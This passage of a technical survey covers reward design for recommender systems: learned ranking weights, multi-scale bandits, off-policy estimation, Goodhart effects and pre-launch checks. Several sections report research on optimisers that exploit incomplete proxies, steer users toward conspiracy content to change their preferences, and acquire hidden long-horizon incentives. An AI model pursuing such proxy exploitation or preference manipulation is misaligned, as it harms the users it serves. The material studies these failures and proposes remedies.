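Milli and colleagues applied their rule to data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction means a user valued the link, and measured the faithfulness of the other five reactions by how strongly they correlated with it. For each month of 2017, they estimated the weights and used them to rank the following month's links.

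The rule put the most weight on loves and wows, whereas the weights that ignored noise favored loves and likes. Its rankings had more value than those from the noise-blind weights or Facebook's five-to-one weights. They also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites. The result on value is partly circular, because the love reaction is used to define both the weights and the measure of success. The other two results are stronger evidence, since they rely on fact-checkers and expert ratings that weren't used to set the weights. But no users saw these rankings, so the test can't show how readers or publishers would have responded.

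### Treating the weights as an action

A team that has settled on a long-term outcome can use it to learn the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) treats the list of weights as a bandit's action. The paper covers two short-video platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users. The ranker combines predictions of nine behaviours, such as likes and shares, so each action is a list of nine weights. The reward is the outcome for a user whose recommendations were ranked with those weights.

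To collect data, the team randomly varied the weights used for 4.5 million users for three weeks. They advise against drawing each weight uniformly from a range. With eight weights, the chance that all fall in the middle 80% of their ranges is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so most users would get at least one extreme weight. Drawing from bell curves centred on the current weights gives more data about modest changes.

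The simplest off-policy estimate relies on visits where the old and new policies agree. It fails here because almost no user will have had exactly the nine weights being evaluated. The method instead counts users with similar weights, and counts those with closer weights more heavily. Defining "similar" narrowly leaves few users and a noisy estimate, while defining it broadly includes users whose weights were quite different.

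If the team simply picked the weights with the highest estimate, it would often pick weights that had looked good by luck in a small sample. It therefore maximises a pessimistic figure:

lower bound = estimated reward − 1.96 × standard error

Suppose one set of weights has an estimated reward of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.08, and another has 1.05 with a standard error of 0.01. Their lower bounds, two standard errors below the estimates, are 0.94 and 1.03, so a method that maximizes the lower bound picks the second set even though its estimated reward is lower.

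The usual standard error is too small when a few users dominate the estimate. Jeunen and colleagues widen the margin of error using an effective sample size, which is one divided by the largest share of the weighted reward that comes from any single user. If one user accounts for half of the weighted reward, the effective sample size is two, however many users are in the log. In simulations, intervals with this correction reached their intended 95% reliability with, on average, about a sixtieth of the data needed without it.

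Retention was still too noisy to serve as the reward. The estimates for the new weights were consistent with a 300% increase, which no change to a recommender could produce. The team replaced retention with a "learnt reward", a metric they had fitted on past A/B tests to detect changes in the north star as reliably as possible.

They then ran two 14-day live tests, with 6.4 million users on platform A and 10 million on platform B. The control groups kept the existing weights, which the company had chosen for their correlation with retention and then tuned by hand over several rounds of experiments. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change.

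| Metric | Platform A, one set of weights | Platform B, separate weights for each feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned weights raised the learned reward in both tests, so the offline estimates had correctly predicted the direction of the change. Retention rose significantly only on platform B, where the team also let the weights differ between feeds, so some of the gain may come from that flexibility. Next-day returns over two weeks are also a rather short-term measure for a method that aims at long-term growth.

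### A slow policy that chooses among fast ones

The best weights may differ between users as well as between feeds. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) train two policies that learn at different speeds. The fast policy picks each recommendation and learns from immediate feedback such as clicks and likes. The slow policy picks the weights that the fast one uses and learns from outcomes such as whether the user comes back.

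The streaming service could apply the method in four steps:

1. Choose a small set of weightings, such as the click-heavy and episode-heavy ones.
2. Train a fast policy for each weighting on the log of clicks and second-episode plays. One log is enough for all of them, because only the calculation of the reward changes.
3. Assign the weightings to subscribers at random for a month, and record who renews.
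4. Train the slow policy on those records to choose a weighting for each kind of subscriber.

Once the system is running, the slow policy chooses a subscriber's weighting and the matching fast policy chooses her shows. The same procedure can add levels above these for outcomes that take even longer.

Suppose 62% of new subscribers renew under the click-heavy weighting and 60% under the episode-heavy one, while for long-standing subscribers the figures are 85% and 88%. The slow policy will learn to use the click-heavy weighting for new subscribers and the episode-heavy one for the rest. By the 16σ²/δ² rule, detecting the two-point difference takes about 9,500 new subscribers per weighting. In the earlier example, detecting the effect of showing B once instead of A took about 140,000 per show. A weighting can have a much larger effect on long-term behaviour because it influences every recommendation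 for a month.

The slow policy also needs less data because it has few options. With ten kinds of subscriber and three shows, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, recommendation policies. A slow policy that picks one of two weightings for new subscribers and one of two for long-standing ones has only four options. Rastogi and colleagues justify this with PAC-Bayes theory, which relates the data a learner needs to the distance between its final policy and its starting assumptions. For a learner that starts with no preference among N policies, this distance is log N, which is 11.0 for 59,049 policies and 1.4 for four. The slow policy therefore needs roughly an eighth as many long-term results. The plentiful short-term data have already ruled out policies that do badly on every weighting.

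The drawback of this saving is that the slow policy can choose only among the fast policies it is given. Show B beats Show C on both clicks and second-episode plays, so a fast policy that puts positive weights on those two signals will never choose Show C. If Show C did the most for renewals, the service's operators would never find out.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In one, a language model held five-turn conversations with a second model playing a user who was either a child or an expert. The slow policy chose how to weight the preferences that guided each response, and another language model evaluated the result. The other two simulations applied the method to a conversational recommender and a large-scale recommender. The researchers report that it was effective in all three. But simulated users follow rules that researchers wrote, and real subscribers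 may respond less consistently when the weights change.

### Weights that change with the time slot

Some organisations have no single outcome to maximise. Radio Télévision Suisse (RTS), a Swiss public broadcaster, has to reach a wide audience and also has duties to local culture and minority voices. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a system that suggests films for a television slot and learns from the curators who make the final choice.

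The system gives each film five scores between 0 and 1, for likely audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels, and how soon the broadcaster's rights expire. It combines them using weights that depend on the slot:

w(x) = softmax(Ux + b)

Here x describes the slot, including the time, day, channel and season. The system learns U and b, and the softmax function turns the resulting numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one film scores 0.9 for audience and 0.2 for novelty, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the weights for a Saturday slot are 0.7 for audience and 0.3 for novelty, the first film wins by 0.69 to 0.52. If the weights are reversed for a Wednesday slot, the second film wins by 0.68 to 0.41.

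The system explores by Thompson sampling on U and b, which varies the trade-offs between objectives instead of adding random noise to each film's score. It learns from whether the curator selects a film. Curators can also mark which objectives mattered for a decision, and the system moves that slot's weights towards the objectives they marked. Each suggestion comes with a breakdown of each objective's contribution.

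The system calculates the predicted chance of acceptance by applying a logistic function to a total score between 0 and 1, so the result always lies between 50% and 73%. The scores can still rank films, but the system can never predict that a curator will probably reject one.

Maëtz and colleagues replayed 75 past decisions from four regular time slots. They counted how often each method's top ten included the film the curator had chosen, and how often it included at least one film that met the curators' rules for the slot, such as showing family films on Saturdays.

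| Method | Curator's own choice in the top ten | A suitable film in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that vary with the slot | 14 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Fixed weights set with curators | 15 | 69 |
| LinUCB | 14 | 71 |
| Audience only | 2 | 61 |
| Thompson sampling with one set of weights | 1 | 60 |

Varying the weights found a suitable film five more times than the fixed weights did, but found the curator's own choice one fewer time. These are small differences in a small sample. Finding one suitable film in ten is also an easy test, since ranking by audience alone passed it 61 times.

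The team attributes the gap between 74 and 60 to the varying weights, because both methods use Thompson sampling. A comparison with LinUCB suggests a smaller benefit. LinUCB adds the slot's features and the film's scores in one linear formula, and the slot's features are the same for every film competing for that slot. Apart from its margin for uncertainty, LinUCB therefore also ranks films by a single learned set of weights. It found a suitable film 71 times, only three fewer than the method with varying weights.

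### Where the value judgement goes

Arguably, none of these methods removes the value judgement. The weights that Jeunen and colleagues learned serve whatever outcome the company chose. The Facebook weights rest on the assumption that a love reaction indicates value. RTS's system learns from curators, who also supplied the rules for judging its suggestions.

The best reply is that people can judge outcomes better than they can judge weights. A manager can give reasons for preferring renewals to minutes watched, and colleagues can dispute them, but nobody has good grounds for saying whether a share should count for 3.1 likes or 3.4. If shares and likes matter only as signs that a subscriber will stay, the right ratio is an empirical question that experiments can help answer. The company then has to defend one choice of outcome instead of nine weights.

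Learning from experts can also expose differences between what they recommend and what they do. At RTS, the fixed weights, which came from discussions with curators, led to more novel films in all four slots. The weights learned from curators' past decisions led to more diversity in three slots and better use of films whose rights were about to expire, also in three. It isn't clear which set better represents what the curators want, especially as the fixed weights matched their choices slightly more often. Maëtz and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two "reflects organisational priorities".

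Learning weights from an outcome works only for interests that the outcome includes. If the streaming service learns all its weights by maximising active days, the weight on exposure for new creators will fall to zero, because moving impressions from Show B to Show C reduces active days. More data will only make the estimate of that loss more precise. The service has to set the creators' share by hand, for example by guaranteeing them 10% of impressions, and use the data to learn the weights on signals that predict active days.

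## What goes wrong when the reward is optimised hard

The loss of new creators' exposure under a reward based only on active days is an example of Goodhart's law, which economists usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward can work reasonably well when a system compares a few shows, but poorly when the system compares thousands, retrains every day and acts on every small difference. The system may sacrifice whatever the reward omits, pick items whose reward overstates their value, or serve impulses that people don't endorse. Creators and audiences may also change their behaviour in response.

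### An objective left out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a system whose objective covers only some of what its designer cares about. They describe the world as a list of L attributes, each with a minimum value. The designer's utility, U, and a cost, C, both rise with each attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. The system gets a proxy for U that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

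They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy, and increase its score.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes. For a streaming service, x could be viewing and y the variety of shows that find an audience. The true value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The reward counts only x. If the service starts with both at 3 and uses its spare resources first, it passes through these states:

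| Viewing, x | Variety, y | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step increases viewing without reducing variety, so the true value rises. After that, each unit of variety lost adds less viewing than the one before (0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08). The system keeps reducing variety because variety doesn't count towards the reward. The best feasible state has viewing and variety both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

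Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of content recommendation with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total utility eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two attributes they put in the reward.

They also prove a stronger result, that optimising an incomplete proxy can push utility below any level. This requires that going too far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that the second requirement often fails. If the service in the example starts with both attributes at 2, optimising the proxy raises its true value from 4 to 4.25, because variety can't fall below zero. Neth also points out that the first requirement excludes any utility function with a lower bound.

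Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition. Optimisation eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. This condition holds when the service starts at 3 and 3, but not at 2 and 2. A team can apply it to new creators by asking whether any achievable rise in active days would make up for giving them no impressions at all. If not, the team shouldn't let a bandit maximise active days without some protection for creators.

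The reward keeps rising during this failure, so operators can detect it only by tracking a separate metric, such as the number of creators who reach any audience.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the system improves the others. Guaranteeing new creators 10% of impressions does something similar. The second is to revise the proxy regularly. They prove that the two together lead to the best feasible state if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility per unit of resources used. Neth replies that a team able to measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Neth's less demanding alternative is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall, then build a new proxy. The team would only need to judge whether things are getting better or worse, though even that may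 be difficult.

### Picking the most overrated item

A reward that covers every objective can still be wrong about particular items. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that match people's values almost everywhere. They prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect, an error about a single state can lead a strong optimiser to the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls a railway junction with four settings. Its proxy is correct about three of them but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains collide. They also find conditions under which such a proxy exists even though it responds to every attribute people care about. These results show that disastrous proxies can exist, but they don't show that ordinary errors usually produce them.

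Ordinary errors cause a milder problem that grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the streaming service scores each show as

score = v + e

where v is its true number of active days per impression and e is an error. Across shows, v has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while e has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. Both follow bell curves and are unrelated, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. If the service picks the highest-scoring of n shows, then on average

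winner's score = 0.30 + 0.10 mₙ

winner's true value = 0.30 + 0.036 mₙ

where mₙ is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The true value rises more slowly because real differences between shows account for only 0.06²/0.10², or 36%, of the variance in scores. The difference between the two lines, 0.064 mₙ, is the amount by which the score overstates the winner's value.

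The last column of the table adds a rare fault. One show in 1,000 gets a score of 1.0 whatever its quality, perhaps because of a logging error. The average true value of these shows is 0.30.

| Candidates, n | mₙ | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.454 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.551 | 0.390 | 0.382 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.624 | 0.417 | 0.343 |
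| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.685 | 0.439 | 0.300 |

With ordinary errors, a larger catalogue still produces a better winner, but the overstatement of the winner's value grows from about 0.10 to 0.25 active days. With rare faults, the winner's true value rises at first as the catalogue grows, then falls back to the catalogue's average, because a large enough catalogue almost certainly contains a faulty score.

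A bandit corrects some overestimates by itself. If a show looks good after a few lucky clicks, the bandit recommends it again and the estimate falls. But it can't correct an error in the reward, because the same error recurs every time it recommends the show.

An operator can detect the problem by comparing forecasts with 60-day outcomes, separately for shows the system picked and shows it displayed at random. If only the picked shows fall short of their forecasts, selection is the likely cause. The service can then shrink each score towards the average, keeping 36% of its distance from that average. A score of 0.624 becomes 0.417, which is the expected value of the top-scoring show among 1,000 shows without faults. When all scores are equally reliable, shrinking corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. When some are less reliable, such as those of new shows, it also stops the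 system from favouring shows merely because their scores are noisy.

Shrinking doesn't help with faults that the team doesn't know about. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of options. Suppose the service picks from the top 1% of its 10,000 shows. About ten of those 100 shows will have faulty scores, and the average true value will be about 0.39, compared with 0.30 if it always picked the top show. Without faults, the quantiliser would reduce the average from 0.44 to 0.40.

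### Engagement and what people say they want

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In the company's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when the newest tweets came first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people also said they wanted the tweets this ranking selected.

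The team recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, before the person could see them. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. Only the order was random, so the study compares two selections of tweets for the same person and does not measure the effects of using either ranking over time.

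The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the newest-first ranking, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
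| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less. An operator who looked only at the overall average would conclude that engagement and stated preferences agreed. The operator has to compare the two within each type of content to find the conflict.

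The team then simulated a ranking by stated preference, choosing the ten tweets each reader most wanted from the 20 or so collected. This selection contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Survey answers are therefore an imperfect reward too, and a service may need a separate objective for harms that users don't mind.

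Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them. Milli and colleagues also measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may not last. They contrast their results with a 2023 field experiment by Guess and colleagues on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, which lasted up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents in general. Both findings could be right, since a tweet can annoy someone without changing her wider attitudes.

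### How creators and audiences respond

A field experiment that changes the ranking for some readers also fails to measure any effect the ranking has on what publishers write. Publishers write the same posts for both groups, so if a platform's ranking encourages angrier posts, readers in both groups will see more of them. The same problem could affect the Twitter audit, because some of the tweets in the newest-first timeline may have come from people who had learned what the engagement ranking promotes.

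Counting any emoji reaction as five likes, as Facebook did, can change which posts are worth publishing. Suppose a calm version of a post would get 300 likes, while a provocative version would get 100 likes and 60 angry faces. The calm version wins by 300 to 160 if an angry face counts as one like, but the provocative version wins by 400 to 300 if it counts as five. A publisher can learn this without knowing the weights, by seeing which of its own posts reach more people. The link with misinformation that Facebook's researchers found could reflect changes in what publishers wrote, in which existing posts Facebook promoted, or both.

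Creators can also weaken a more carefully designed proxy. The surrogate index from the earlier example credits a click with 11 active days if the subscriber plays a second episode, and with one day otherwise. Suppose Show B's creator starts ending first episodes on cliffhangers. Second-episode plays rise from 32 to 50 per 1,000 impressions, but active days stay at 400. The index now predicts 30 × 1 + 50 × 11 = 580 active days. An operator who tracks the ratio of actual to predicted active days will see it fall from 1 to 0.69, but only after the 60-day results arrive.

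Click rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each see one recommendation. Half click with a probability of 0.12 and half with a probability of 0.04, which gives 80 clicks and a click rate of 8%. If misleading pictures drive away half of the second group, the remaining 750 subscribers produce 70 clicks and a rate of 9.3%. The rate rises even though total clicks fall, because the subscribers who left are no longer counted. Reporting total clicks and the number of active subscribers alongside the rate would expose the loss.

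### Whether a longer horizon is safer

Rewarding longer-term outcomes would discourage some of this behaviour, because people who leave stop generating reward. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to get more reward by changing what people want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the user's own evaluation of each action depend on θ, which represents her current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. They argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning in effect maximise

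Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

where each action aₜ earns reward according to the preferences that the user has at that moment.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he sees gives a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and every later one gives +100. The total is −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and 100 after three. If leaving Bob alone gives no reward, a system that maximises reward over one step will leave him alone, while one that maximises it over three steps will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always make the change.

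*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a related danger. A reward assigns slight value to an intermediate step, and a policy that maximises average reward stays at that step instead of going on to the real goal. If a streaming service rewards its system when subscribers open the app, as a step towards watching something, the system could keep bringing them back without finding them anything to watch.

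The case against short horizons is that they ignore harm that builds up. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the subscriber trust later recommendations less, so a one-step system chooses it, while a longer-horizon system can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Message fatigue follows the same pattern, as did Facebook's removal of quality signals from feeds.

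Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive for one kind of harmful influence and create an incentive for another. A system might learn to avoid clickbait, because lost trust eventually reduces viewing, but also learn to make viewing compulsive, which takes longer but increases viewing for longer. The right horizon depends on which harms are likely on a given service and whether those harms eventually lower the reward.

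### How a short-horizon system can regain the incentive

Choosing a one-step reward doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if an action would improve a system's results but the system doesn't learn to take it. They built a simple test in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self:

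reward = 1(cooperated last time) − ½ × 1(cooperates now) − ½

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it never does. A one-step learner optimises only the current reward, so it should never cooperate, and basic one-step learners almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each one's reward still covered only one step. Learners that cooperated tended to get better results, so the selection process copied them. A product team may unintentionally apply the same kind of selection when it trains several bandits and keeps the one with the best monthly retention.

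Krueger and colleagues also found that cooperation sometimes persisted without selection. They tested a learner that estimates the immediate reward of each action and usually chooses the best one, much like an ε-greedy bandit. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. Cooperating raised the next reward, and the learner's cooperative choices mostly followed other cooperative choices, so it overestimated the immediate reward of cooperating.

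In a simulated news service, showing a reader an article increased their interest in similar articles and affected whether similar readers kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further and narrowed the audience more quickly towards a single type of reader. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it can show that this training amplifies such changes but not how large they are on a real service.

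Retraining on a long-term metric has a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose videos by their expected effect on total session watch time. That total also depends on what the system recommends next, although each decision seems to be optimised only one step ahead. If a team repeatedly deploys such a system, records the results and retrains it, the cycle matches policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy.

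Suppose a conspiracy documentary reduces a new viewer's watching by 10 minutes tonight, but once she has seen one, each further documentary adds 5 minutes. The reward is total minutes tonight and over the next ten visits. The current system shows such documentaries on 10% of visits, so the first one is worth

−10 + 10 × 0.1 × 5 = −5 minutes

and the system avoids showing it to new viewers. For people who have already seen one, however, another documentary adds minutes, so the retrained system shows them one on every visit. In the next round of data, the value of the first documentary rises to

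−10 + 10 × 5 = 40 minutes

and the system starts recommending it to new viewers as well. All this takes is two rounds of retraining and enough exploration to observe the first documentary's effect.

A bandit regularly retrained on 60-day active days can follow the same path, so its effective horizon may be closer to 60 days than to one recommendation. Carroll and colleagues prove that the process reaches the full reinforcement-learning solution if the estimates are accurate enough and users' responses are stable. On real services, noisy estimates, changing audiences and filters that add variety weaken the effect, but researchers have not established by how much.

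### Proposed remedies

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. For example, a streaming service could rotate several bandits between groups of subscribers. Context swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level of basic one-step learners in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation, where the drift was more realistic.

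Another approach is to change whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the one-step reward, and find a weakness in each. The table lists six of the objectives.

| Evaluate recommendations by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Changing her preferences can pay |
| Her preferences at the end | Rewards manipulation even more freely, because her earlier objections don't count |
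| Her preferences at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her develop better ones, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Her preferences at each moment, using only policies that leave their natural development unchanged | May leave the system with almost nothing useful to do |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

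The last rule protects Bob, because his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. It also permits some influence: if someone is stuck between two careers and every version of her would rather pursue either than remain stuck, the system may encourage one of them. A streaming service would struggle to apply the rule literally, because it would have to know how each subscriber's tastes might develop. It could at least keep a small group of subscribers on a simple ranking and check whether everyone else's tastes are drifting away from theirs.

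The two-speed method by Rastogi and colleagues limits what the long-horizon part of a system can do, because the slow policy only picks from a few weightings or, in another version, sets how strongly to demote suspected clickbait. With so few options, it has little scope to plan a sequence of recommendations that would change a particular subscriber's views. It would still pick a weighting that encourages compulsive viewing if one were available and raised renewals, so someone has to check each option before the slow policy can use it.

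## Checking a reward before launch and testing it live

A team can do some of this checking before launch, using data it already has. Offline results need care, though: at Netflix, a 1.6% offline gain became a live gain of 0.006%. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack published a protocol for deciding whether a proposed reward deserves a live test. It needs a log in which the system chose arms at random with known probabilities, and it asks five questions in order:

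1. Do arms with a higher average proxy also have a better average long-term outcome?
2. Does the service need a contextual bandit, or would a simpler policy do as well?
3. Does the signal appear often enough for a bandit to learn from it?
4. Are the margins of error on the offline estimates honest?
5. How long will the delays make the live test?

The individual checks aren't new, but their order matters because a team should look at a reward's estimated benefit only after the reward has passed the earlier checks. Passing all five checks means only that a live test is worthwhile. The protocol sets no numerical thresholds because a handful of arms and one log provide too little evidence to justify them.

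### Agreement across arms

The first check guards against the surrogate paradox. In the simulation described earlier, the proxy's correlation with the outcome was 0.77 among individuals but −1.0 across arms. Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the proxy's errors favoured the better arms. The correlation was similar among individuals, at 0.80, but +1.0 across arms, and the policy found the best arm.

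They had built the bias into that simulation by hand, so they also showed how a routine mistake can produce it. Using a public dataset of forest plots, they treated the seven types of tree cover as arms, a correct choice as the outcome and a classifier's confidence as the proxy. Engineers often give rare classes extra weight when training a classifier, and the team increased this weight in four steps. By the second step, the policy was 27% less accurate than always choosing the most common type, even though the correlation between proxy and outcome was still positive both among individuals (0.32) and across arms (0.21). The correlation across arms turned negative at the third step and fell to −0.82 at the fourth, when the policy was 83% less accurate.

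The arm-level check therefore gave a clearer warning than the individual one, but only after the harm had begun. A rank correlation describes the order of all the arms, but a bandit mostly uses the top-ranked ones, so a team should also check the long-term outcome of the arm that the proxy ranks first.

Thumbtack's deployed system chose among about five push messages and learned from a same-day signal. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert within 30 days, but messages that drew the signal more often tended to have lower conversion rates, with a correlation of about −0.8. Measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation positive. With five messages, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time, so the negative correlation is suggestive evidence at best. Lee and colleagues still recommend removing the same-day reward, which seems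 sensible when another candidate is available, since dropping a suspect reward does little harm and keeping a bad one could reduce conversions for weeks.

### Whether context helps

A contextual bandit costs more to build and maintain than one fixed message, so the protocol compares it with simpler policies. Comparing only the arms' averages can miss the benefit of matching messages to users. Lee and colleagues simulated five kinds of user and five messages. Each message converted 40% of the users it suited and 15% of the others, so its overall conversion rate was 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. A test for differences between the averages found none, yet a contextual policy doubled the conversion rate to 40%.

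The opposite mistake is to credit personalisation with a gain that has another cause. In another simulation, conversion rates ranged from 17% to 23% across messages but did not vary between users, so there was nothing to personalise. A contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it learned to avoid the weaker messages.

Comparing the policy with the best fixed message exposes this mistake, but a team may not know which message is best. In 31% of the simulated runs, the message that looked best in the training data wasn't the best in the later data. A bandit can protect against choosing the wrong message, but one that ignores context might protect just as well.

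### How often the signal appears

Two rewards can favour the same arm and still differ in how quickly a bandit learns from them. Lee and colleagues simulated one reward observed on every event and another observed on only 10% of events. Both rewards led to the best policy when the bandit was trained on the whole log at once, so their offline estimates were equal. When the events arrived in sequence, the bandit with the frequent reward was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

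To simulate learning from a log, the team used replay, a method described in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). The bandit goes through the logged visits in order and chooses an arm at each one. If its choice matches the logged action, it receives the reward and learns from it. Otherwise it skips the visit, because the log has no result for the arm it chose. If the logged actions were chosen uniformly from K arms, about 1/K of the visits match. A log of 9,000 visits therefore gives the bandit about 3,000 results with three shows and about 300 with 30. Because of this, Lee and colleagues use replay only to compare the shape and order of learning curves, not their exact heights.

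The effect also appeared in data from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public software package. After 18,000 rounds, a bandit with the frequent reward had closed about 76% of the gap between random choice and the best policy, compared with about 39% for a bandit that saw the same reward on a tenth of events.

A more frequent signal helps only if it favours the right arms. Suppose the streaming service credits each second-episode play with 11 active days and gives other clicks no reward. Show B then averages 0.352 per impression and Show A 0.132. Crediting the other clicks with one day each makes non-zero rewards nearly four times as common. But Show A gets most of those clicks, so the gap between the two shows shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16, and telling them apart takes almost twice as much data. The service may still want to include the clicks because they bring real active days, but it shouldn't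 expect them to speed up learning.

### Estimating a policy from a log

An off-policy estimate also depends on the logged visits that match the policy being evaluated. Suppose the service logged 9,000 visits, with each show equally likely to be recommended, and wants to know what would happen if it always recommended Show B. By chance, 3,100 of the visits displayed Show B, and these brought 1,240 active days. The service also has a model that predicts 0.35 active days per impression of Show B.

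| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) | 3 × 1,240 / 9,000 | 0.413 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 3 × 1,240 / (3 × 3,100) | 0.400 |
| Direct method | The model's prediction | 0.350 |
| Doubly robust | 0.350 + 3 × (1,240 − 3,100 × 0.350) / 9,000 | 0.402 |

IPS is the simple off-policy estimate from the first section, and dividing by a probability of 1/3 means multiplying by three. Its estimate is a little high because Show B came up more often than expected, and self-normalised IPS corrects for this by dividing by the total weight. The direct method relies entirely on the model. The doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and uses the matching visits to correct it:

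estimate = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ, π) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ) × (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here π is the new policy, pᵢ is the probability of the logged action, q(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted reward for that action, and q(xᵢ, π) is the predicted reward for what the new policy would do. The estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. In a randomised log the probabilities are known, so poor predictions add noise but no bias.

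The estimate can still be noisy. If each impression counts as 0, 1 or 11 active days, as in the surrogate index, the estimate for Show B has a margin of error of about ±0.07. With 30 shows in the log, about 300 visits would match, and the margin would be ±0.22. Detecting that another show is 5% better than Show B takes about 150,000 impressions of each by the 16σ²/δ² rule, or a log of 4.5 million visits if all 30 shows are equally likely.

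Lee and colleagues warn about confidence intervals that look precise but are wrong. One cause is misuse of the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many resampled copies of the data. The range covering the middle 95% of those estimates is a reasonable interval. An analyst who instead builds the interval from the standard error of the estimates' average can make it as narrow as she likes by adding more copies.

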